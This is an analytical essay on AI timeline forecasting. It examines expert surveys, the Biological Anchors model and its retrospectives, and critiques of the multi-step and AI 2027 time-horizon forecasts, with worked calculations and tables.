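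In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks what the world would look like if both dates were right. For about two generations, machines would do AI research better and more cheaply than people, yet there would still be some occupation that they couldn't do. He suspects the researchers chose not to think too hard about this. It is hard to find a better explanation for a gap this size, which had narrowed only to 56 years by 2024.

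Estimates of extinction risk can change greatly with how the question is asked. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that members of the public gave probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". A drop of six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

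Katja Grace, who leads the survey, discusses this result in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. She doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% actually believe the probability is tiny, because someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. She adds that, as far as she knew, nobody had repeated the finding, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily better.

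These are good reasons not to replace 5% with 1 in 20 million. However, her first argument assumes that people have a number in mind before anyone asks, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that a question can also make a risk seem more important than it otherwise would. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open-ended question about their main concern. Portfolio points out that the two surveys don't contradict each other, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

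Survey organizers can misdescribe their own questions. In November 2025, *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its expert panel, stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress. A reader pointed out that the question had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected its description.

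### What averaging can and cannot remove

Suppose AGI will arrive in 20 years, and four researchers guess 8, 16, 24 and 32 years. Each is wrong, but their average is 20 because the errors cancel. Now suppose all four share a mistaken belief that adds 15 years to every guess. They say 23, 31, 39 and 47, and the average is 35. Averaging removed the errors that differed between researchers, but not the 15-year error they shared.

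A larger sample doesn't reduce the shared error. If individual guesses typically stray from the group's average by 20 years, the average of n independent guesses will typically stray from it by 20/√n years. For 1,714 researchers, that is about half a year. The survey's forecast of 35 years would then have a small margin of error and still be 15 years out. Grace and colleagues similarly warn that the range of uncertainty around their 2023 forecast is narrower than in 2022 because more people answered, not because researchers had come to agree.

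AI researchers can easily share errors, since they read the same papers and watch the same product launches. At least one shared error is known, because their typical forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was decades too late.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) provides an extreme example of agreement without independence. It reports how 241 language models answered the survey's extinction question, asked word for word in November 2026. Their answers clustered at 10%, which is also the researchers' median for 2024. But the models learned from overlapping text, which probably included reports of earlier surveys, so 241 matching answers may provide little more evidence than one. Human researchers are surely more independent, though nobody has measured by how much.

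Grace acknowledges that the researchers' predictions vary so much that they must be fairly inaccurate on average, but points out that the group's combined judgement could still be good. If most of the error differs from person to person, averaging the predictions will give a date more accurate than nearly all the individual ones. The spread of answers can't show how much of the error is shared, because a shared error moves every answer equally and leaves the spread unchanged.

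### Who answers, and why ask them

Critics often point to the response rate. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI hadn't bothered to open it, which would inflate the estimates of risk. Self-selection can have a large effect. When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a similar extinction question, the mean was 50.5%, though this was more than two years after the 2023 survey and the wording differed a little.

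Grace has a fairly convincing reply. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants so that the survey would attract more than enthusiasts. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Most usefully, she looked separately at researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Worry about AI is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, yet their median estimate of extinction risk was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

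Her checks mostly concern risk. The known biases, if anything, make the survey's forecast dates too late. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the others did, but they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Even if they were half of the people invited, they would make up 42% of the respondents, and correcting the shortfall would move the date by about 0.08 × 11 years, or less than one year. Missing responses from staff at the leading AI companies could have a larger effect. Portfolio reports that these staff are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to, but nobody knows how many are missing.

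A representative sample of researchers could still be a poor guide to the future. Grace and colleagues argue that researchers are well placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology and how it has progressed. They also concede that AI researchers aren't experts in forecasting and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, which is long enough to learn what current systems can do but far too short to see whether a twenty-year forecast was right.

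Grace also argues that society can't avoid guessing. A government that chooses between regulating AI and speeding it up is already relying on a guess about its benefits and harms. When no trustworthy model exists, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She wants people to treat the survey's numbers as rough estimates, and as a reason for more careful analysis.

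That claim is modest and reasonable. The claim that AI researchers are the best people to ask would be harder to defend, because no group seems clearly better placed than the others. The experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI less than the superforecasters did. But in spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than its experts expected.

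The survey is more reliable as evidence about the researchers themselves. Thousands of them gave a substantial probability to AI causing a catastrophe. Grace points out that this disproves the claim, which people used to make, that nobody who works in AI worries about such an outcome. The claim is false even if none of the researchers can forecast.

### The thirteen-year shift

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year in the previous six years. Researchers may have learned a great deal in that year, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, or they may never have held the earlier date firmly.

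Something must have moved many researchers toward earlier dates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, because some simpler explanations for the change don't work. The survey had expanded from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion. The mix of question forms hadn't changed, and even the fixed-years group in 2023 gave an earlier date than the whole sample did in 2022. Random vagueness in the answers can't explain the change either, because it would mostly average out over so many people.

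In 2022 the researchers estimated that machines able to do every task were 38 years away and machines able to do every occupation were 142 years away. A year later the estimates were 24 and 93 years, falls of 37% and 35%. In 2024 they fell again, by 25% and 20%. Groups that disagreed widely about how far away the milestones were therefore changed their forecasts by similar proportions. Researchers seem to have had a fairly consistent sense of how much faster AI was moving than they had expected, but no settled idea of when machines would reach the milestones.

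Their forecasts for specific tasks changed less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, and the expected date moved only one year earlier on average. For 11 of the tasks, it moved later. If researchers had cut every waiting time by about 35%, a task that was eight years away in their 2022 forecasts would have moved from 2030 to about 2028, roughly twice the actual average shift. Researchers know more about particular tasks than about the automation of everything, so evidence of faster progress should have shown up in the task forecasts too. Part of the larger shift may therefore reflect the excitement around ChatGPT.

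Progress since then has been faster than most forecasters expected, so the researchers were probably right to move their dates earlier. But a guess can move in the right direction and still be bad, so this doesn't make 2047 or 2042 well founded.

Surveying the same people again would help to show whether their forecasts changed because they had learned something or because they were excited. A 2019 follow-up put the exact 2016 questions to people who had answered them in 2016, according to a team member's comment on *2022 AI expert survey results*. But forecast dates had not yet moved much by then, and the 2022 survey went mostly to new people. Researchers could now survey the 2024 respondents again, ask which events had changed their minds, and check whether those who moved their dates for AGI had also changed their forecasts for the tasks they know best.

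## The Biological Anchors forecast and how it fared

Surveys record the dates researchers predict but not their reasons. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate from stated premises when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. TAI is roughly AI that could raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Biological Anchors, was the fullest attempt of its time to replace intuition about AGI with an argument that other people could check.

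As Epoch AI explains, the method treats computing power as a key bottleneck. Cotra estimated how many operations (single additions or multiplications) it would take to train a transformative system using 2020 methods. She then estimated when someone could afford that many.

### How much computing power

Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra looked to biology for comparisons. She estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumed that a machine would need about ten times as many, partly because human inventions tend to use more energy than their natural counterparts.

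That is the cost of running the system. To get the cost of training it, she used a formula that amounts to

training operations = operations per second × seconds per lesson × number of lessons.

Cotra based the number of lessons on how much data existing neural networks need as they get larger. The length of a lesson, which she called the *effective horizon length*, is roughly how much experience it takes to determine whether the system did well. That might be one word for a system learning grammar and a year for one learning to run a research project. She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

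Suppose the system needs 10¹⁴ lessons. If each lasts a second, training takes 10¹⁶ operations per second × 1 second × 10¹⁴ lessons, or 10³⁰ operations. If each lasts a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, training takes 3 × 10³⁷ operations. Lesson length alone changes the answer by more than seven powers of ten.

Cotra therefore split this approach into short, medium and long lessons, and added three other yardsticks.

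| Yardstick | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Takes about 1,000 times the computation a brain performs by age 32, or 10²⁷ operations | 5% |
| Neural network, short lessons | Takes about 10³¹ operations | 20% |
| Genome | The system has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, but needs long lessons | 10% |
| Neural network, medium lessons | Lessons last hours or days | 30% |
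| Neural network, long lessons | Takes about 10³⁸ operations | 15% |
| Evolution | Takes as much computation as all animal brains have ever performed, or 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |
| None of these | Takes more than the evolution yardstick allows | 10% |

Some of these figures are very rough. For evolution, Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a brain like a nematode worm's, and multiplied their combined operations per second by the time since neurons first appeared. For the lifetime yardstick, she chose the factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily". She also ruled out amounts of computing power that companies had already used, and gave less probability to amounts slightly above them, because if those amounts were enough, somebody would probably have built the system already.

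The weights are her own judgement, and she wrote that they depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

### When somebody could afford it

Cotra then forecast the price of computing power, spending on the largest training run, and improvements in algorithms that let developers get the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters combine the three into *effective computing power*. If a company can afford twice as many operations and new algorithms make each one twice as useful, its effective computing power quadruples.

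The table shows her main inputs and their sources. The growth figures and her comments on them come from Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

| Input | Cotra's figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the brain | 10¹⁵ operations a second | Measurements of synapses, converted to computer operations by analogy |
| Computing power of the machine | Ten times the brain's | Analogy with other inventions, plus judgement |
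| Number of lessons | Grows with the size of the network | Measurements on much smaller networks |
| Length of a lesson | One second to several years | Guess |
| Weights on the yardsticks | 5% to 30% each | Guess |
| Price of computing power | Halves every 2.5 years | Measured trend, plus judgement |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years until 2040 | Recent trend for 2025, then a guess based on company finances |
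| Operations needed for the same result | Halve every 2 to 3.5 years | Measurements on image recognition, slowed by judgement |

After 2040, spending would grow more slowly until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, a limit Cotra based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. She considered her hardware forecasts the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she hadn't interviewed any hardware experts. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

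On these figures, effective computing power grows each year from 2025 by a factor of about 1.3 from cheaper chips, 1.4 from higher spending, and between 1.2 and 1.4 from better algorithms, or roughly 2.3 to 2.6 in total. Combining this growth with the yardsticks gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*.

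The rate of growth has a large effect on the date. The time needed to close a gap is

years = powers of ten in the gap / log₁₀(yearly growth).

In a hypothetical example, a gap of seven powers of ten closes in 7 years if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, and in about 13 years if it grows 3.5-fold. So two people can agree on how much computing power AGI needs and still disagree by years about when it will arrive.

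Hadshar shows how Cotra's forecast changes with superforecasters' growth rates. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters expected the price of computing power to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4 years. With these figures, Cotra's median moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the chance of transformative AI by 2070 was about 35%. But when the organisers asked the superforecasters for that chance directly, using a definition based on economic growth, their median answer was 3.75%. They evidently rejected some part of the model other than its growth rates, which narrows the question of why their own forecast was so much lower.

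### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the method in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with several generations of forecasters. One is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to match people, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but AI had not matched people by 2010.

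Yudkowsky's main objection is that the amount of computation the brain uses is no guide to how much an engineered system needs. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive as soon as a computer can draw 20 watts. People know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argues that brains and chips use computation just as differently, and that people find the computing comparison plausible only because they know less about how each uses computation.

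Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extend a graph of available computing power, but he thinks they know almost nothing about how much AGI needs at each level of knowledge. He adds that they can't work this out from biology, because the requirement falls as researchers learn more.

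The 20-watt example shows that brains and machines can use the same resource but need different amounts of it. A forecaster therefore needs a reason to expect the resource to be connected to intelligence in the same way in both. There is more reason to expect this of computing power than of electricity, because scaling laws link computing power to how well neural networks perform. These laws are a reason to think that some amount of computing power might be enough for AGI, but not that the amount should be close to the brain's.

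Yudkowsky also cited a rule attributed to Charles Platt, that people always predict AI thirty years ahead, and noted that the 2020 report's median of 2050 fits it exactly. The match justifies suspicion, but it is weak grounds for rejecting the calculation, since a sound method could also give thirty years. He suspected that the rate of algorithmic progress was the input uncertain enough that the model could be made to produce a date that already felt reasonable.

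Yudkowsky tested that rate against history. If researchers had been halving the computing power they needed every two or three years, someone using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing power. He thought this was absurd, because in 2006 researchers didn't know how to train networks with many layers. His test was informal, but it raised doubts about the rate, which later turned out to be the forecast's least accurate input.

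### What a wide range of yardsticks claims

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, defends the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms of the method but still finds it useful for setting rough limits on the date.

Cotra's anchors range from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ operations, which reflects how uncertain she was about the computation AGI would need. A sceptic can reject the brain as an estimate of that requirement but still think that developers will need less computation than evolution used. If they also accept the growth forecasts, they can estimate a rough latest date for AGI without knowing how anyone will build it.

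Yudkowsky considers a version of this reply in his dialogue, where his imaginary opponents ask how he can call their estimate both uninformative and predictably too late. He admits that the question is partly fair. He answers that the biological method gives very little information about the date, and that he has other reasons to think AGI will come sooner.

The defence works better for the yardsticks than for the rest of the model. Cotra gave a huge range of probable training requirements but used single values for important growth rates. In a critique that Alexander quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research called the model overconfident for this reason. If the growth rates could plausibly have been very different, the model's range of arrival dates was too narrow, even with so much uncertainty about training requirements.

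### Davidson's model of AI speeding up AI research

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson, who had earlier devised the semi-informative priors, published a successor model in a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective computing power.

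In Davidson's model, AI helps close this gap by speeding up the design of chips and algorithms as it takes over more research tasks. This leads to more capable AI, which can take over still more tasks. Investors also spend more once they see how valuable AI has become. At a steady growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, a 10,000-fold gap would take about seven years to close, but Davidson expected it to take about three.

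Adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander. Trent Kannegieter, who studied the model and presented his review to Davidson, gave five arguments for making its dates later. Others later found errors in the growth rates, and correcting these would make the dates earlier. Publishing an argument lets critics examine it, but they may focus on the wrong part.

### What the retrospectives found

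In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Alexander compared Cotra's forecast with what had happened since. He found that her premises had held up well. AI had improved largely because companies built enormous data centres, and researchers could still express improvements in algorithms as a multiple of computing power. Her forecasts of chip prices and spending were fairly close. No new approach had replaced deep learning, though Yudkowsky had thought this likely if AGI took decades.

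Her median date, in the 2050s, fared much worse. By then most forecasts put AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, which made hers look about twenty years too late. The size of the error is still provisional, because this compares her forecast with newer forecasts rather than with the arrival of AGI.

Alexander relied on John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which used Epoch AI's measurements of growth since 2020. The table compares those measurements with what Cotra and Davidson expected. The expected growth in physical computing power is implied by the other two figures.

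| Growth per year | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Physical computing power | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective computing power | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

In Crox's own comparison, Davidson's model did even worse, predicting about 2.5-fold growth against about 12-fold observed. Effective computing power therefore grew three to five times as much each year as the models had assumed. The models underestimated physical computing power partly because neither allowed for companies running their training for longer. Most of the error, however, came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of developing models falls threefold each year, though it credits better data as well as new training techniques.

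Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of six image-recognition systems released between 2012 and 2019. The number of operations needed to match the 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve a narrow, well-defined task more directly. That adjustment was in the wrong direction, but even the original figure was far below 3-fold a year. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and that matching a 2012 image-recognition system had become easy.

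The next table shows how much this matters. It starts from the roughly 10²³ operations used to train the leading model of 2020 and assumes constant growth, an assumption neither Cotra nor Davidson made.

| Operations needed | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ (lifetime) | 2027 | 2024 |
| 10³¹ (short lessons) | 2034 | 2028 |
| 10³⁵ (near the middle of Cotra's range) | 2042 | 2032 |
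| 10³⁸ (long lessons) | 2047 | 2035 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2052 | 2037 |

For the middle row, correcting the growth rate moves the date ten years earlier. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow from 2025. Faster growth also makes the choice of yardstick less important, since the gap between the earliest and latest dates shrinks from 25 years to 13. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible biological comparison, a brain-sized system with lessons lasting hours to days, hardly changes the model's result, although critics had focused largely on the strange comparisons.

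Cotra let readers change the inputs, but her own forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in 2026. Some people noticed the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist remarked, almost as an aside, that the algorithm forecast depended on one paper about image recognition. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, correctly predicted faster progress.

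The date may have had practical consequences, because Open Philanthropy was one of the largest funders of AI safety work. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) says he believes badly reasoned timelines controlled its funding, and invites readers to prove him wrong.

### Auditing an argument and auditing an intuition

Crox and Alexander could find Cotra's mistake because she had written down a rate of algorithmic progress, which they could compare with measurements without waiting for AGI. They could then correct the rate and see how much the forecast date changed. Cotra had also written that she knew least about algorithms, so a reader in 2020 could have known to check that estimate, though not what the right figure was.

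The audit is less complete than it appears. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox also cut the computing power needed for AGI from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², based on a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The faster growth in Epoch AI's numbers alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The cut alone would have moved it to 2032.

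So only about half of the change in the date comes from faster growth, the one correction of the two that is based on measurements. The computing power AGI needs was the most uncertain input in 2020 and still is. If AGI arrives much later than 2030, the estimate of that computing power may turn out to be the bigger mistake.

An intuitive forecast from 2020 is much harder to audit than Cotra's. Suppose a researcher said in 2020 that 2050 felt right for transformative AI, and now says 2032. She might explain that she had underestimated algorithmic progress. That could be true, but she could also have thought of the explanation after reading about Cotra's mistake. She never gave a rate of progress, so nobody can check whether she had the wrong one in mind or work out what she would have forecast with the right one.

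Intuition may still have given a better date. Yudkowsky once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously, and that date is closer to current forecasts than Cotra's median was. Nobody could tell from the date alone how much of that success was luck, but Yudkowsky also wrote down some of his reasons, so readers can check how well they have held up. He expected AGI before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better first. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding quickly, so Yudkowsky looks right about the direction of Cotra's error, even though the new approach he emphasised hasn't appeared.

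Readers can partly check an intuitive forecast if the forecaster also predicted nearer-term events, as Kokotajlo did in *What 2026 Looks Like*. They can find his misses, but they can't change one of his assumptions and rerun the scenario. They can't yet check a forecast made in 2020 that gave only a date for AGI.

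## Forecast models that run on judged inputs

Two later models, also with published inputs, gave opposite answers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied the chances of ten necessary steps and got 0.4%. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a future in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year, and they published forecasting models to explain why they thought the date was plausible. A reader choosing between the two has to examine inputs that neither group could measure.

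### Ten steps and a product of 0.4%

Ari Allyn-Feuer directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders is an OpenAI engineer who has won prizes in several forecasting competitions. They wrote their paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

They took the contest's definition to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and that people are already using on a large scale by 2043. A system that outperformed every expert but cost $1,000 an hour would not count.

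They estimated the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
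| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Most of the pessimism comes from the five technical steps. Even with no risk of regulation, war or other disruption, the product would be only 1.1%.

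The lowest number, 16%, depends heavily on how much computing power AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. They thought AGI might need far more or far less than that, and expected computer hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, looked into the details and thought their estimate of the computing power needed to run such a system was far too high. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, he recalls that their median was 8 to 10 powers of ten above what GPT-4 used.

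But even if Kokotajlo is completely right and the third step is certain, the product rises only to 2.5%, so the paper's conclusion seems to hold without its weakest input. Critics have therefore tended to attack the method of multiplying many steps.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the danger in this method the *multiple-stage fallacy*. A forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, because people seldom give any step a probability above 80% or 90%. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%. In August 2015, Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%, by listing six stages and giving him roughly even odds at each. Trump won the nomination the following year.

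Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can go wrong if those probabilities don't take full account of the earlier successes. Suppose AGI is easy to build in half of all possible futures and hard in the other half. Each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success in the easy futures and a 10% chance in the hard ones. At the outset, each step has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.1%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is about 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or 17%. The first few successes would be strong evidence that AGI is easy, so the probability assigned to each later step should be nearly 90%.

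Forecasters can also leave out routes to an outcome that skip a step. For example, the paper's second step requires AGIs to learn faster than people do. A critic might object that a slow learner would be enough, since a company could train one system for several years and then copy it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise both objections themselves, and concede that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of algorithm. Their one firm assumption about how AGI will be built is that it will run on transistors made in expensive factories, and they defend it over many pages. They also say they adjusted the later probabilities to account for success at earlier steps. In a world on its way to cheap AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than they do now, but they also expect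 higher risks of war and regulation, so the adjustment lowered some of the probabilities.

This is a fair answer to the charge that they ignored the conditions, but it doesn't show that they adjusted enough. By the third step, the imagined world already has AGI that learns faster than people, yet they still doubt that AI will speed up hardware progress much. Someone who expects such a system to be an excellent engineer should raise the odds for running costs, robots and chip production together. Moving those odds from 16% to 50%, 60% to 90%, and 46% to 80% respectively makes the final answer eight times higher, up from 0.4% to about 3%, which is still far below what the contest's judges believed.

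Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that the result surprised them and was much lower than their intuition. They trusted the product, but they could also have taken the surprise as a sign that they had missed a route or underestimated how much the steps depended on one another. A forecaster whose argument and intuition disagree this much has to make another judgement about which one to revise.

### Extending the trend in task length

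The models behind *AI 2027* need far fewer steps. The first milestone they forecast was a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, which it calls the time horizon. The simpler of the two models extends the trend in these measurements.

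The number of doublings from one horizon to another is

doublings = log₂(required horizon / present horizon).

Going from one hour to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the average over most of METR's data, the increase takes 52 months. If each takes four months, which is closer to the recent pace, it takes 30.

The forecasters also considered a faster kind of growth, which they call *superexponential*, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24, and n doublings take

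4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months.

For 7.4 doublings this is about 22 months. The table extends the calculation to longer requirements.

| Required horizon | Doublings from one hour | Seven months each | Four months each | First takes four months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 52 months | 30 months | 22 months |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 77 months | 44 months | 27 months |
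| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 14.3 | 100 months | 57 months | 31 months |
| Tasks of any length | No limit | Never | Never | 40 months |

If doublings come at a steady pace, the forecast depends heavily on how long a task AI must be able to do, and the forecasters disagreed widely about this. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, required tasks of about ten years, while a colleague required six weeks. On the accelerating curve, that disagreement hardly matters, because the last doublings take almost no time. The shape of the curve matters far more, and nobody had measured it. The original model gave acceleration a 45% weight, and the forecasters themselves chose the 10% by which each doubling is shorter than the last.

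Lifland later tried to check that choice. Without looking at what his answers would imply for the model, he estimated how much harder it is to go from one-hour to four-hour tasks than from one-week to four-week tasks, and then compared weeks with years. The first comparison implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the one before, and the second implied about 30%. In the simplified calculation above, the horizon becomes infinite after 57 months with a 7% reduction and after 13 months with a 30% reduction. He settled on 8% for the next model, partly because 30% fitted past data badly. He called these estimates weak evidence, but thought they were substantial relative to the little other evidence he had.

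The AI Futures Project and METR's researchers have made the same argument for acceleration. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. No number of steady doublings reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever exists, time horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

The conclusion follows if AGI of that kind is coming, but the argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. Horizons could double steadily until shortly before AGI arrives. The group accepts that this is conceivable but guesses that the acceleration will start earlier, because skills such as planning and correcting mistakes matter more in long tasks and carry over from one long task to another. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about how AI systems learn.

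### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a detailed critique of the models and their code.

Much of it concerned the accelerating curve. The original model started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon became infinite after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't affect this result, so a system that started at 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day.

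titotal also showed how little the data could do to settle the shape. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's measurements about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which measurements to ignore or why the trend might change. They put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never.

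The group preferred its second, more complicated model, which began with the date when AI would master a set of research engineering tasks called RE-Bench. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores on these tasks, but titotal found that the code didn't use the curve and that the forecasters had entered the date by judgement.

In its reply, the group accepted several of these points. The calculation of how much AI speeds up AI research had a bug, and fixing that alone delayed the median by nine months. Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, plus a few the group found itself, moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500. It also agreed that one of its arguments for acceleration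 was flawed, that the parts of the second model fitted together badly, and that many different curves fit the data.

It didn't accept that the model was bad or that it had put too much weight on acceleration, and said that 45% now seemed too low. In response to titotal's 15-nanosecond example, it argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This reply is sensible, but the date still depends on the present doubling time and on how quickly the doublings shorten, and the forecasters had chosen that rate of shortening by intuition.

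In December 2025 the group added a disclaimer to the original timelines forecast, saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and that this is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. titotal agrees that the evidence is insufficient but draws the opposite lesson, and declined to offer an alternative model.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

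That same month, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

The new model used a slightly easier milestone, the *automated coder*. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After the change, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

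Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved both dates earlier again, Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. New measurements from METR suggested faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

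Reducing the required horizon from three years to one is easier to criticise than shortening the doubling time, but it probably mattered less. It removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each takes four. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 saves about 19 months in going from a one-hour horizon to a three-year one. Being impressed by a model is also some evidence, since if a system is more useful than its horizon suggests, a shorter horizon may be enough. However, nobody else can repeat the observation, and Kokotajlo could have reacted to the same model by choosing two years or six months.

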